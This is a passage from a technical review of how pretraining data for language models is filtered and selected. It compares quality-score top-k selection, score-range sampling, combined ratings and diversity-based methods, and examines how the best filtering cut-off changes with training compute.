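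The combined score is an odd choice for top-k selection, though. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which ratings vary most, but it doesn't determine which end of a direction is better, so the highest-scoring text isn't necessarily the best.

The first component is easier to interpret because it closely follows ratings for knowledge and difficulty. When He and colleagues selected only the text that scored highest on this component, accuracy was 15 points lower than with randomly selected text on HellaSwag and 10 points lower on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge was slightly higher. Wettig's group saw a similar pattern when they selected the text that required the most expertise, though they used a different pool and rating method.

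### Is diversity the reason?

He and colleagues conclude that top-scored text does badly because it is too uniform. As evidence, they took 1,000 random texts from each band, converted them to embeddings, and plotted these in two dimensions using UMAP. Texts from wider bands were more spread out.

The plots are weak evidence. UMAP mainly keeps neighbouring points together, and it can distort the distances between points that are far apart, yet the group measured distances after this step. Better measurements would probably still find more variety in a wider band. That would not show that variety caused the better benchmark results, because other things change as the band widens:

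- The average score falls. If the score ranks some of its top pages too highly, replacing them with lower-scored pages will help even if the dataset doesn't become more varied.
- The mix of subjects and formats changes, and this can move benchmark results by itself. In the *Organize the Web* experiments, most of FineWeb-Edu's advantage came from its mix.
- The share of machine-written text may change. Nemotron-CC had already gone through filtering, and part of it consists of web pages rewritten by a language model. Several rewrites of one page could all score highly and crowd into the narrowest band.

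To test the explanation, a developer could vary diversity while holding the scores fixed. They could start with an unfiltered pool, remove near-duplicates and machine-written text, and build two pairs of datasets, all the same size. One pair would contain only high-scored pages, and the other would cover a wider range of scores. Both datasets in a pair would have the same distribution of scores, but one would be as varied as possible and the other would consist of similar pages. All four would need the same shares of subjects and formats.

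If diversity is what matters, the varied dataset should produce better models in both pairs, and the varied high-scored dataset should do at least as well as the varied wide-range one. If the scores are inaccurate at the top of the range, the wide-range dataset should produce better models even when diversity is equal. The developer would have to train several models on each dataset, since differences of half a point are within the noise.

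The experiment closest to this comes from Fan, Xian and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning*. They removed the lowest-scored 40 to 50% of FineWeb and then selected about 10% of the dataset by maximising

λ × average quality score + (1 − λ) × diversity of the set

When λ is 1, only the quality score counts. The experiments tested a series of values of λ with three measures of diversity, using models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 400 billion tokens. Two of the measures reward a set for containing dissimilar texts or for covering the pool well, and giving some weight to either produced better average results than the quality score alone. The third measure rewards a set for spreading evenly over the independent directions of the embeddings, and adding it made the results worse.

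The two positive results are more relevant than the plots by He's group because diversity was the aim here rather than a side effect of a wider band. But the average score also falls as λ decreases, so errors in the score could again explain part of the gain. The third measure's failure suggests that a selection can become more diverse by some reasonable definition and still be worse for training.

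Fan and colleagues also found that the diversity term sometimes picked extremely poor text. When they used the third measure, first removing the lowest-scored pages raised the average from 44.3% to 45.0%. This gives some support for drawing from a wide range of scores while excluding the lowest.

### Over-filtering and Goodhart's law

In 2021, Gao proposed an explanation that doesn't depend on diversity. He suggested that his models got worse under strict filtering because the score stops tracking usefulness when a developer selects on it too hard. He cited Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people optimise for it.

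Gao tried six settings of GPT-3's random threshold, which discarded between 41% and 93% of pages. Average accuracy over 13 tasks fell at the stricter settings. A shortage of data can't explain the drop, because each of his 1.3-billion-parameter models had the same amount of training text, roughly 10 billion tokens. On almost every task, some looser setting beat the strictest one.

Scores on several individual tasks stayed near chance or were too noisy to show a trend, and the best setting differed from task to task. Every setting let some low-scored pages through, so Gao compared stricter with looser sampling but did not test plain top-k selection.

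Gao had in mind a specific version of Goodhart's law, in which a score equals true quality plus an error. Pages at the top of the ranking then tend to have both high quality and a lucky error. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected quality of a page whose score is s above average is

expected quality = s × V_quality / (V_quality + V_error)

where V stands for variance. Suppose the two variances are equal. A page scored 2 above average then has an expected quality of 1 above average, and a page scored 4 above average has an expected quality of 2. The error halves the benefit of selecting by score, but a higher score is still better. This kind of error can make strict filtering disappointing, but it can't make accuracy fall.

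Something else must cause the fall. The scoring errors might be more extreme than the real differences in quality, so that the very highest scores are mostly mistakes. Or filtering might remove a kind of text that models need for some tests, and the scores of individual pages wouldn't show this loss.

Gao's measurements favour the second possibility. Besides the drop in book-like pages described earlier, he found that the share of pages resembling abstracts of medical papers began to fall at an even looser setting. He chose these two kinds of text because they resemble the material in two of his tests, LAMBADA, in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, and PubmedQA, which has questions about medical research. Accuracy on both tests fell after the matching text had become rarer. The link is plausible but loose, because accuracy on LAMBADA dropped only once the filter was discarding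 about 20 percentage points more of the pages than when book-like text became rarer. Gao attributes this delay to differences between the tests and the text collections he compared them with.

The same decline doesn't always occur with newer classifiers. Nait Saada's group found that accuracy on ARC-Easy mostly kept rising as the filter became stricter. Gao's reference set was pages linked from Reddit, while some of the group's sets were questions and answers like those in the benchmarks. The point at which a filter becomes too strict therefore probably depends on how well its reference set matches the test. Gao did not expect his thresholds to carry over to other classifiers or tasks.

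### A score for which top-k selection won

*FIRE* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the main result in favour of top-k selection. The team combined Wettig's four ratings into one and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens from the SlimPajama collection. Taking the highest-rated text worked better than sampling, and the lower sampling temperatures they tested worked better than the temperature of 2 that Wettig's group had recommended.

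Their explanation is that a combined rating already selects varied text, because pages can reach the top by being strong in different ways, so random sampling adds less. In a two-dimensional plot of the 1,000 top-rated texts for each rating, those chosen by the combined rating were more spread out than those chosen by a single one. This evidence has the same weakness as the plots by He's group. That group's own combined score gave poor results with top-k selection, so combining several ratings is evidently not enough by itself.

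The temperatures in the two experiments may not be comparable either. Wettig and colleagues rescaled their ratings to a standard deviation of 1 before sampling. Xu and colleagues built their rating from win rates, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred a page to a randomly chosen one. They multiplied each win rate by two weights and added up the results:

combined rating = Σ (win rate × reliability × independence)

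The combined rating is a sum over the four ratings. Win rates and reliabilities lie between 0 and 1, and the four independence weights add up to at most 2 because their squares add up to 1, so the combined rating lies between 0 and 2. At a temperature of 2, the best possible page would be at most exp(2/2), or about 2.7, times as likely to be drawn next as the worst possible page. On Wettig's scale, two pages only two standard deviations apart have the same ratio.

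The description of the experiment doesn't mention any rescaling. If there was none, sampling at a temperature of 2 was close to uniform random choice, so it is unsurprising that top-k selection did better. The result would still be evidence against sampling at low temperatures, but not against the rule that Wettig's group tested.

The benchmark averages also need some caution, because scores on two of the eight tasks were near or below chance. The combined rating with top-k selection averaged 50.0%, compared with 47.5% for random choice and between 47.5% and 48.1% for the four separate ratings. But on PIQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it scored 59.7%, almost 4 points below random choice. Top-k selection also did worse on everyday reasoning in the experiments by Wettig's and He's groups.

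### Why the results differ

The quality of the score probably matters more than the sampling rule. In *How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs*, Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues (2026) compared scores at the same level of strictness, using each method to keep 10% of C4, a cleaned web dataset of 184 billion tokens. They then trained models with 800 million parameters on 524 billion tokens, so each model saw its data almost 30 times. They summarised the results as an "effective model size", the size that a model trained on all of C4 would need to do equally well.

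| Training data | Effective model size |
|---|---|
| All of C4 | 800 million |
| Random 10% | 713 million |
| Top 10%, language model judge | 1.5 billion |
| Top 10%, quality classifier | 797 million |
| 10% with the lowest perplexity | 301 million |

The judge was a language model asked whether a text would be informative for pretraining, and the score was the probability that it answered "yes". Top-k selection with this score easily beat training on everything, while top-k selection with perplexity did far worse than random choice. Sachdeva and colleagues chose top-k selection because they expected the judge's score to be reliable, but they did not test whether sampling with the same score would do better. They also used an older kind of model, T5, and fine-tuned the models before most of the tests.

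The results also depend on how strict the cut-off is and whether the pool has already been filtered. In an unfiltered pool, a moderate cut-off removes a lot of junk and still leaves a wide range of text. The 40% selections in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification* came from a pool with no earlier quality filter. Models trained only on web text averaged 50.2% on the language benchmarks with the pages that DCLM's classifier scored highest, 48.9% with the most varied pages, and 47.7% with a random selection. He's group started from a pool that Su and colleagues had already filtered, so lowering the cut-off let in less junk. Their narrowest band also held only a small part of that pool.

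An experiment on German text also suggests that most of the benefit of filtering comes at low thresholds. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes models with 2.7 billion parameters trained on text scored by a German version of the FineWeb-Edu classifier. More than half of the corpus fell into the lowest band, from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold to 2 improved average performance on German tasks, but raising it beyond 3 brought no further gain.

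Training length is another difference. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, models trained on quality-filtered datasets had a strong lead at first, but it shrank as training continued. After 400 billion tokens, models trained on FineWeb-Edu and on a DCLM-filtered version of FineWeb were still ahead of one trained on all of FineWeb. In a separate test with a more repetitive pool, the model trained on the top 20% started well but finished behind one trained on the unfiltered pool. A comparison that stops early can therefore favour a strict filter that would lose in a longer run.

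*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) took this much further by repeating a small pool of raw web text many times. Models with at least 330 million parameters eventually predicted three test collections better when trained on the whole pool than when trained on any of five filtered versions. The strictest filter kept only about 2% of the pool, so its models had to repeat a very small amount of text many times. But models trained on the half kept by the loosest filter also did worse than those trained on the whole pool.

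Wettig's, He's and Xu's groups each had enough selected text to train without repeating any, so repetition can't explain their results. In a larger training run, the highest-scoring text might run out, and a wider range of scores would then also help by supplying more distinct text.

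## Can several scores, or direct selection for diversity, do better?

Sampling from a wide range of scores weakens a filter's bias toward certain pages, but each page's chance of selection still depends on one number. A developer can instead rate pages on several qualities, or measure how varied a whole set of pages is and look for a more varied set. Researchers have tested both ideas, mostly on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. Several well-weighted scores usually work better than one, and adding diversity to a quality score also helps. Selecting for diversity alone has had little effect.

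### Why an average of ratings still acts as one score

Suppose a developer rates every page for coherence, depth and accuracy, then averages the ratings. The average is a single number, so top-k selection still takes one end of a single ranking. If the ratings are correlated, that ranking will look much like the ranking by any one of them. For n ratings with equal variance and a correlation of ρ between every pair,

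correlation of the average with each rating = √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n )

The correlation between the equal-weight average and any one of its ratings is 0.79 for four ratings with pairwise correlation ρ = 0.5, and 0.95 for two ratings with ρ = 0.8. Changing the weights does little when ratings are as similar as those two. Weighting them 3:1 gives an average that has a correlation of 0.95 with the average from weighting them 1:3.

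Averaging can also count the same quality several times. If three of four ratings measure roughly the same thing, the fourth has little influence, however useful it is.

### Meta-rater: learning the weights

One way to set the weights is by experiment. *Meta-rater* (Zhuang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) collected 25 scores for every page of SlimPajama, a 627-billion-token dataset. Eleven came from trained models, including the FineWeb-Edu classifier, the four QuRating scores and four new ratings for professionalism, readability, reasoning and cleanliness. Three measured similarity to books, Wikipedia and mathematical text, and the rest were simple counts such as the number of words.

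The group drew 256 random sets of weights for the 25 scores. For each set, they selected the pages with the highest weighted sum, trained a tiny model of 18 million parameters on them and measured its loss on held-out text. They then fitted a regression to predict the loss from the weights, used it to search a much larger number of weightings, and averaged those with the lowest predicted loss.

They tested the results on models with 1.3 billion parameters and 30 billion training tokens, using eight tasks:

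| Scores combined | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| The 4 new ratings | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| All 11 ratings from trained models | 45.5% | 46.6% |
| All 25 scores | 44.7% | 47.0% |

Random choice gave 43.8%, and the best single score, QuRating's educational value, gave 46.2%. All three plain averages did worse than that score. Going from 11 scores to 25 made the plain average worse, probably because of double counting. The three likeness scores correlated above 0.95 with one another, and several of the counts correlated above 0.85. The learned weights gave educational value the largest share, 5.6%, and writing style 0.05%.

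The lead over the best single score is only 0.85 points, and producing the ratings took about 1.4 times as much computation as training the 1.3-billion-parameter model. A developer can reuse the ratings, however, and for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, they would add 17% to the training computation.

The advantage over random choice held at larger model sizes. It was 1.7 points at 3.3 billion parameters. At 7.2 billion parameters and 150 billion tokens, the paper reports 55.2% against 52.1% for random choice. But the category scores for random choice average 52.9%, so the gain is probably 2.4 points rather than 3.1.

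Meta-rater still selects the top k documents by one number. Some of the variety in its data comes from a separate rule that fixed the share of each source in SlimPajama. When Zhuang and colleagues selected from Common Crawl alone, scores fell in all three task categories, and the average dropped by about 1.8 points.

### FIRE: a penalty for overlap

FIRE, the combined rating that did better with top-k selection than with sampling, sets its weights without training any small models. Xu and colleagues sorted the pages by each of the four QuRating scores and divided each ranking into intervals. They measured each interval's win rate against randomly chosen pages, which puts all four ratings on a common scale. They define a rating's reliability as the win rate of its top interval.

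The independence weights are meant to prevent double counting when ratings overlap. Each pair of ratings gets a number that is higher the less the two overlap. A rating's weight starts as the sum of the numbers for its pairs, and repeated rounds then adjust it so that differing from a distinctive rating counts for more.

The penalty for correlated ratings is mild. Suppose three ratings are equally reliable, A and B have a correlation of 0.8, and C has a correlation of 0.2 with both. If independence is 1 minus the correlation, the weights settle at 0.52 for A, 0.52 for B and 0.68 for C. A and B together have 61% of the total weight. They would have 67% if all three ratings counted equally, and 50% if A and B counted as one rating.

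In the tests described earlier, combining two ratings with FIRE gave an average of 48.4%, combining three gave 49.6%, and combining all four gave 50.0%. A plain average of the four gave 47.1%, slightly below random choice, and asking GPT-4o to apply all the criteria in one prompt gave 47.8%. More than half of FIRE's gain over random choice came from a single test, the easier half of ARC. A refined version of FIRE, which recalculates the overlap separately for different parts of the ranking, reached 50.4%, but the difference from 50.0% is too small to mean much.

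### QuaDMix: different weights for different subjects

A score that works for science pages may work badly for sport. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *QuaDMix*, therefore chose weights separately for each of 26 subject domains. They combined three scores (DCLM's classifier, FineWeb-Edu's classifier and a language model judge like the one Sachdeva's group used) and ranked pages within each domain. A page at rank r, where 0 is the best and 1 the worst, then gets this many copies:

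copies = (2 / (1 + exp(−λ(ω − r))))^η + ε if r ≤ ω

copies = ε if r > ω

The cut-off is ω, λ and η shape the curve above it, and ε gives the remaining pages a small chance of being sampled. Each domain has three weights and four curve settings, so there are 182 numbers to choose in total.

QuaDMix gets its breadth from the mix of domains rather than from sampling across score ranges. Its formula resembles score-range sampling, but the parameter search kept ω at 0.1 or less, η between 0 and 1, and ε at 0.001 or less. Pages above the cut-off therefore get between one and two copies, and a page outside the top tenth of its domain has at most a one in a thousand chance of being sampled.

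To choose the settings, Liu and colleagues trained 3,000 models with 1 million parameters each and fitted a regression to the models' losses on questions and answers from OpenHermes, one of the sources of DCLM's reference set. Training these small models took about 3,000 GPU hours, more than the roughly 2,300 needed to train one of the 530-million-parameter models they used for the final test.

Those final models trained on 500 billion tokens. On nine tasks, random selection averaged 32.3%, an optimised mix of domains without quality scores 33.6%, top-k selection with FineWeb-Edu's classifier 37.4%, and QuaDMix 39.0%. A version of QuaDMix tuned on the training questions of five benchmarks reached 39.5%, but at least four of those benchmarks were also in the final test, so that figure shows how well the method can be tuned to chosen benchmarks.

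Combining scores seems to matter more than the domains do. With a single score, QuaDMix matched plain top-k selection at 37.4% for FineWeb-Edu, was 0.6 points higher for DCLM, and was 0.3 points lower for the judge. Using the two classifiers together gave 38.7%, and including the judge added only 0.3 points.

QuaDMix also gives evidence against sampling from a wider range of scores. Its standard selection has 30 billion tokens, about the top 5% of the pool, so training repeated it almost 17 times. When the group loosened the cut-off to admit 90 billion tokens, the average fell to 36.8%, and at 180 billion it fell to 35.1%. The search had tuned the other settings for narrow selections, which may have disadvantaged the wider ones, but a drop of almost four points is hard to explain that way.

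### ODiS: the top of every component

All three methods above end with one ranking, at least within each domain. He and colleagues proposed keeping several rankings and taking the top of each. Their algorithm, ODiS, works as follows:

1. A GPT model rates a sample of documents on 11 qualities: coherence, conciseness, correct wording, depth of knowledge, richness of knowledge, reasoning, educational value, practical helpfulness, difficulty, factual accuracy and completeness.
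2. Principal component analysis subtracts each rating's average and finds the eigenvectors of the table of covariances between the ratings. Each eigenvector is a list of 11 weights, and the weighted sum of a document's ratings is its score on that component. Scores on different components are uncorrelated.
3. The developer keeps the components that account for most of the variance. The standard version keeps four.
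4. For each component, a small language model (RoBERTa) learns to predict the score from the text, and then scores the whole pool.
5. The token budget is divided evenly among the components. ODiS takes the highest-scoring documents on each one and merges the results.

In the experiments, each component supplied 25 billion tokens, and the four selections overlapped by less than 2%.

Two ratings are enough to see what this does. Suppose that depth and coherence each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. (Most pairs of real ratings in the ODiS data had correlations below 0.5.) The two components are

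first = (depth + coherence) / √2, with variance 1.8

second = (depth − coherence) / √2, with variance 0.2

The first component is general quality and has 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between the two ratings. Here are five invented pages, with ratings measured from the average:

| Page | Depth | Coherence | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook chapter | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.83 | 0 |
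| Rough lecture notes | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Well-written small talk | −0.4 | 1.0 | 0.42 | −0.99 |
| Garbled patent text | −1.0 | −2.2 | −2.26 | 0.85 |
| Spam | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.83 | 0 |

The textbook chapter scores highest on the first component. The lecture notes score highest on the second because they are high on depth and low on coherence, which is typical of pages at the top of that component. A page two standard deviations above average on the second component and average on the first is 0.63 above average on depth and 0.63 below average on coherence. The garbled patent text is a close second on the second component, although it is below average on both ratings, because this component depends only on the difference between them.

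ODiS reaches a wider range of text because its components are uncorrelated. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a page's score on the second component doesn't predict its general quality, so the top of that component contains good, middling and poor pages in about the same proportions as the pool. With four components and an even split, about three quarters of the data is chosen without regard to the first component. ODiS is in effect an indirect way of sampling from the whole range of general quality. A useful control would take a quarter of the data from the top of the first component and the rest at random, to test whether selecting on the other components is better than random selection.

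The direction of a component is also arbitrary. Reversing every sign in an eigenvector's list of weights gives another eigenvector, and software may return either. In the example, reversing the second component would select the small talk and reject the lecture notes. The first component is easy to orient when most ratings rise along it, but neither end of a later component is clearly better. Three such components can be oriented in eight ways, giving eight different datasets, and He and colleagues describe no rule for choosing among these.

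The ratings also use different scales, with maximums of 3, 4 or 5, and subtracting the averages doesn't remove that difference. Depth of knowledge, reasoning and difficulty all go up to 5. The first component follows knowledge and difficulty closely, perhaps partly because their scales are longer.

Despite these problems, models with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 65.97% on five tasks with ODiS, compared with 63.20% with random choice. The best evidence for keeping the rankings separate comes from using the same four components in other ways. Top-k selection by any one component gave at most 62.5%, which is worse than random choice, and top-k selection by their average also did worse. The single-component selections had different strengths. Selecting by the third component gave better results on HellaSwag (61.8%, against 44.8% for the fourth), while selecting by the fourth gave better results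 on the easier half of ARC (70.4%, against 55.5% for the third).

The group also varied the number of components, keeping the budget at 100 billion tokens:

| Components | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57.05% |
| 2 | 61.74% |
| 3 | 62.64% |
| 4 | 65.59% |
| 5 | 65.57% |
| 6 | 66.54% |

ODiS did not beat random selection until it used four components. He et al. conclude that the benefit levels off after four, but the best result came with six.

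The main comparison lists 65.97% for what looks like the same four-component setting, or 66.30% when recalculated from the individual tests. This is the 0.7-point gap mentioned earlier as a sign of noise. The group says it averaged several experiments but gives no spread. The lead over random selection is several times larger than the gap, but the differences among four, five and six components are not clearly larger than it.

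### DATAMASK: rewarding good sets

The remaining methods measure the diversity of the selected set directly, which is hard to compute because the value of adding a document depends on which are already in the set. An ordinary greedy search, which adds the best remaining document at each step, took Fan and colleagues 78 hours for a pool of just 100,000 documents.

Their own method, DATAMASK, selects documents by trial and error. It starts by giving every document a probability of selection. It then uses these probabilities to draw 128 random sets and computes each set's weighted sum of quality and diversity, the objective described in the previous section. It raises the probabilities of documents in the better sets, lowers those of documents in the worse ones, and repeats the process up to 10,000 times. The method cut computing time by about 99%. To fit the data into memory, the group split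 FineWeb into blocks of a million documents, so the diversity term never compares documents in different blocks.

For quality, they added up the DCLM score, the FineWeb-Edu score and a score for resemblance to pages cited by Wikipedia, and dropped documents with a low total. For diversity, they rewarded low average similarity. They gave the quality and diversity terms equal weight. Selecting 1.5 trillion tokens took 15 hours on 384 GPUs, compared with about two days to train the test model.

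The model, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 400 billion tokens, averaged 48.1% on 12 tasks. Unfiltered FineWeb gave 44.9%, FineWeb-Edu 46.8%, and a selection by DCLM score alone 46.9%. The best alternative was a version of FineWeb with cleaned-up page text, at 47.2%. The group also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that uses 680 million of its parameters for each token. After 300 billion tokens it scored 52.6%, compared with 50.7% for FineWeb and 52.2% for the DCLM selection.

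Part of the lead over FineWeb-Edu comes from using three quality scores. When the group gave diversity no weight, the combined score still did better than FineWeb-Edu's.

### Spokes: comparing what pages teach

Most diversity measures compare embeddings. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, compared gradients instead. A page's gradient is the list of changes that training on the page would make to a model's parameters, so two pages count as similar if a model would learn much the same thing from them. The objective is

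α × log(average quality) + (1 − α) × log(Vendi score of the gradients)

where the Vendi score is the effective number of different documents and the quality score comes from FineWeb-Edu's classifier. Setting α to zero selects for diversity alone.

Lee and colleagues computed gradients for the last two layers of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. Each page's gradient had about 200 million entries, which a random projection compressed to 1,024. Spokes then gives every page a weight. In each round, it raises the weights of pages that improve the objective and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It stops after fewer than 20 rounds, and the pages with the highest weights form the training set. Weighting and selecting the pages took about 8 GPU hours. Computing the gradients takes more compute, which Lee and colleagues name as the method's main limitation.

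They selected half of two pools and trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. The scores are averages over ten tasks:

| Selection | DCLM pool | FineWeb pool |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 52.5% | 45.1% |
| Removing pages with similar embeddings | 52.5% | 44.0% |
| Top half by quality | 53.0% | 44.6% |
| Spokes, diversity alone | 52.9% | 45.6% |
| Spokes, diversity and quality | 54.0% | 46.5% |

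Selecting for diversity alone gained 0.4 and 0.5 points over random selection, and selecting for both diversity and quality gained 1.5 and 1.4. On the DCLM pool, the joint selection had a lower average quality score than the top half by quality (2.95 against 3.18) but produced a better model. This is consistent with the case for sampling from a wider range of scores.

The joint selection's 1.9-point lead over quality filtering on FineWeb is less convincing than it looks, because 1.4 of those points come from BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions. The quality-filtered model scored 49.5% on BoolQ and the joint one 63.7%, even though their training sets had 87% of their documents in common. A difference of 14 points from such similar data is probably mostly noise. On the other nine tasks, the joint selection leads by about 0.6 points. Leaving out BoolQ increases the lead of diversity alone over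 random choice on FineWeb to about 1.4 points.

### Leverage score sampling: favouring what is missing

*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* uses a cheaper rule. It picks the pages whose embeddings add most to the volume that the selected pages span. For a candidate page with embedding z,

leverage score = Σ (z_i² / (σ_i² + λ))

The sum runs over independent directions in the embeddings of the pages already selected. Here z_i is the candidate's component along direction i, σ_i² is the share of the selected text in that direction, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero.

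If 90% of a selection's content lies in a cooking direction and 10% in an astronomy direction, another page purely about cooking has a leverage score of 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and a page purely about astronomy has a score of 1/0.1, or 10. The program would take the astronomy page. As it adds more astronomy pages, their scores fall. The rule doesn't measure quality, so an unusual kind of junk would also score high at first.

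The method is fast because all candidates in a batch share one table of the selected text. It processed a crawl snapshot in about 3 hours, compared with 217 hours for DiSF, an earlier method with a similar aim. Taking eight pages per step cut the method's time to 35 minutes.

In the language tests described earlier, which used 1.1-billion-parameter models, the method beat random choice by 1.3 points when it kept 40% of the web pages, and trailed DCLM's classifier by the same amount. When it kept half of the pages, its lead over random choice shrank to 0.5 points. The improvement of "up to 1.31%" in the abstract is relative to a different method, which selects pages to resemble Wikipedia and books and did worse than random choice.

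The method may be more useful for program code itself, where developers have no agreed definition of quality. When it selected half of a code collection for training alongside DCLM-filtered web text, the model needed 3.9% fewer bits to encode code than one trained on randomly chosen code. When it selected 40% of the collection, the reduction was only 1.9%.

### Which gains are larger than the noise?

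The repeated Arabic runs by AlOtaibi's group, which had a standard deviation of 0.35 points, again give a rough estimate of the noise. The difference between two single runs would then have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points, so a lead of less than 1 point could easily be chance. Other models and tests will have different amounts of noise, as the BoolQ scores show.

| Method | What it rewards | Selection cost | Model size and training tokens | Gain over random or unfiltered text | Gain over a quality filter |
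|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATAMASK | Quality and low average similarity | 15 hours on 384 GPUs | 1.5 billion, 400 billion | +3.2 | +1.2 |
| DATAMASK | Same | Same | 7 billion (680 million active), 300 billion | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Spokes, diversity alone | Varied gradients | 8 GPU hours, plus gradients | 1 billion, 100 billion | +0.4 and +0.5 | −0.1 and +1.0 |
| Spokes with quality | Varied gradients and quality | Same | Same | +1.5 and +1.4 | +1.0 and +1.9 |
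| Leverage score sampling, 40% kept | Volume spanned by embeddings | 3 hours per crawl snapshot | 1.1 billion, 60 billion | +1.3 | −1.3 |

Where the table gives two figures, the first is for the DCLM pool and the second is for FineWeb. For DATAMASK and leverage score sampling, the quality filter is DCLM's classifier, and for Spokes it is FineWeb-Edu's.

DATAMASK's gains over unfiltered FineWeb are well above the yardstick at both sizes. The gains of Spokes with quality over random choice are also well above it, because two pools gave almost the same result. Diversity alone falls short, since even the average of its two gains, 0.45 points, is only 1.3 standard deviations from zero. Leverage score sampling is borderline, with a gain of 1.3 points when it kept 40% of the pages and 0.5 when it kept half.

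Leads over a good quality filter are less certain. DATAMASK's 0.4-point lead on the larger model could be chance, and so could Meta-rater's 0.85-point lead over the best single score. Meta-rater's 2.4-point lead over a plain average of the same 25 scores is much less likely to be chance, which makes careful weighting one of the better-supported ideas here.

Removing pages with similar embeddings did no better than random choice or unfiltered text in any experiment by the Fan, Lee or Zhuang groups. It lowered the average by as much as 1.1 points. Fan's group found clusters of similar pages among both the best and the worst text, so filtering by similarity alone removes good pages as readily as bad ones.

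The main comparisons for DATAMASK and Spokes omit the simplest baseline, a random draw from a wide band of the same quality score. Like both methods, a random draw would admit pages that strict top-k selection rejects, and it would take almost no computation. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the two methods' advantage over quality filters depends on measuring diversity.

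## When does strict filtering win, and when does it lose?

Most of the comparisons so far used one model size and one amount of training, and many had enough text to avoid repetition. The best cut-off depends on model size, the amount of training, and how much text is available. Strict filters do well when a fairly small model needs only a small part of a huge pool, and they lose their advantage as models grow and the best text runs out.

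Researchers measure the amount of training in operations, the single additions and multiplications that a training run performs. The usual estimate is

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 1 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^20 operations.

### Aiming a filter at benchmarks

The broadest evidence on computation comes from an unusual filter. Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, point out that developers keep the filters that raise benchmark scores, so benchmarks are already the hidden target of most filters. Their method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), aims at them openly:

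1. An embedding model turns 10 million documents from the pool into vectors, along with thousands of example questions and answers from the benchmarks' training sets.
2. Each example ranks all 10 million documents by their similarity to it.
3. A document's score is the best rank that any example gives it.
4. A fastText classifier learns to tell the top 10% of these documents from the rest, and then scores the whole pool.

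To reach the top 10%, a document has to be among the 200 or so most similar documents for at least one example. Scoring documents by their average similarity to the examples worked much worse, perhaps because it favours text that loosely resembles all the examples over text that closely resembles one.

The main test used models with 6.7 billion parameters, trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Each filter kept 10% of the tokens in RefinedWeb, the cleaned web text that DCLM's classifier selects from.

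| Selection | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| DCLM classifier | 64.8% | 46.3% |
| BETR aimed at the ten | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| BETR aimed at the 39 | 65.0% | 46.4% |

When BETR targeted the ten standard benchmarks, which include MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, it beat DCLM's classifier on them by 1.7 points. Ten repeated runs with a tenth of the training had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, so the lead is well beyond chance. On the other 39 benchmarks, however, the same model did no better than one trained on unfiltered text. When BETR targeted those 39 instead, it matched DCLM's classifier on both sets. With Nemotron-CC as the pool, the model targeting the ten did beat no filter on the other 39, by 48.5% to 45.0%, but still trailed DCLM's classifier, which scored 50.4%.

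Selecting data for a single benchmark makes the trade-off starker. In runs with 140 billion tokens, a model trained on data that BETR selected for MMLU scored 53.0% on MMLU and 50.8% on HellaSwag. A model trained on data selected for HellaSwag scored 61.5% on HellaSwag but only 28.7% on MMLU, little better than guessing.

Mizrahi and colleagues also compare the computation needed to match BETR's average on the ten benchmarks. Models trained on DCLM's selection from RefinedWeb needed 1.8 times as much as BETR, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. The difference varies widely by test. With Nemotron-CC, models trained on unfiltered text needed 10.4 times as much computation on the easier half of ARC, but only 1.8 times as much on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to.

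### The best cut-off loosens as computation grows

The same group then varied the cut-off, keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% or 100% of the pool. They trained a grid of models on each selection, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1 billion to 152 billion training tokens. They used these runs to estimate how accurate a model would be at each level of compute, given the best split between model size and training tokens.

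With Nemotron-CC, the top 3% gave the best results below about 10^21 operations, the top 10% at around 10^22, and the top 30% beyond 10^23. The group fitted a curve to the best percentage for each pool, with C as the number of operations:

RefinedWeb: percentage to keep = 0.006 × C^0.14

Nemotron-CC: percentage to keep = 0.00004 × C^0.25

For RefinedWeb, 0.006 × C^0.14 gives about 10% when C is 10^23 operations and about 19% when C is 10^25.

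| Operations | RefinedWeb | Nemotron-CC |
|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 4% | 4% |
| 10^22 | 7% | 13% |
| 10^23 | 10% | 22% |
| 10^25 | 19% | 71% |

The 22% for Nemotron-CC differs from the group's own figure of 30% at 10^23 because the group tested only four cut-offs, and 30% was the best of them. The best share of text to keep doubles when computation increases about 140 times with RefinedWeb, but only 16 times with Nemotron-CC. One likely reason for the difference is that Nemotron-CC is the cleaner pool. Its developers removed duplicates across the whole collection and added 1.9 trillion tokens of rewritten text, so a looser cut-off lets in less junk.

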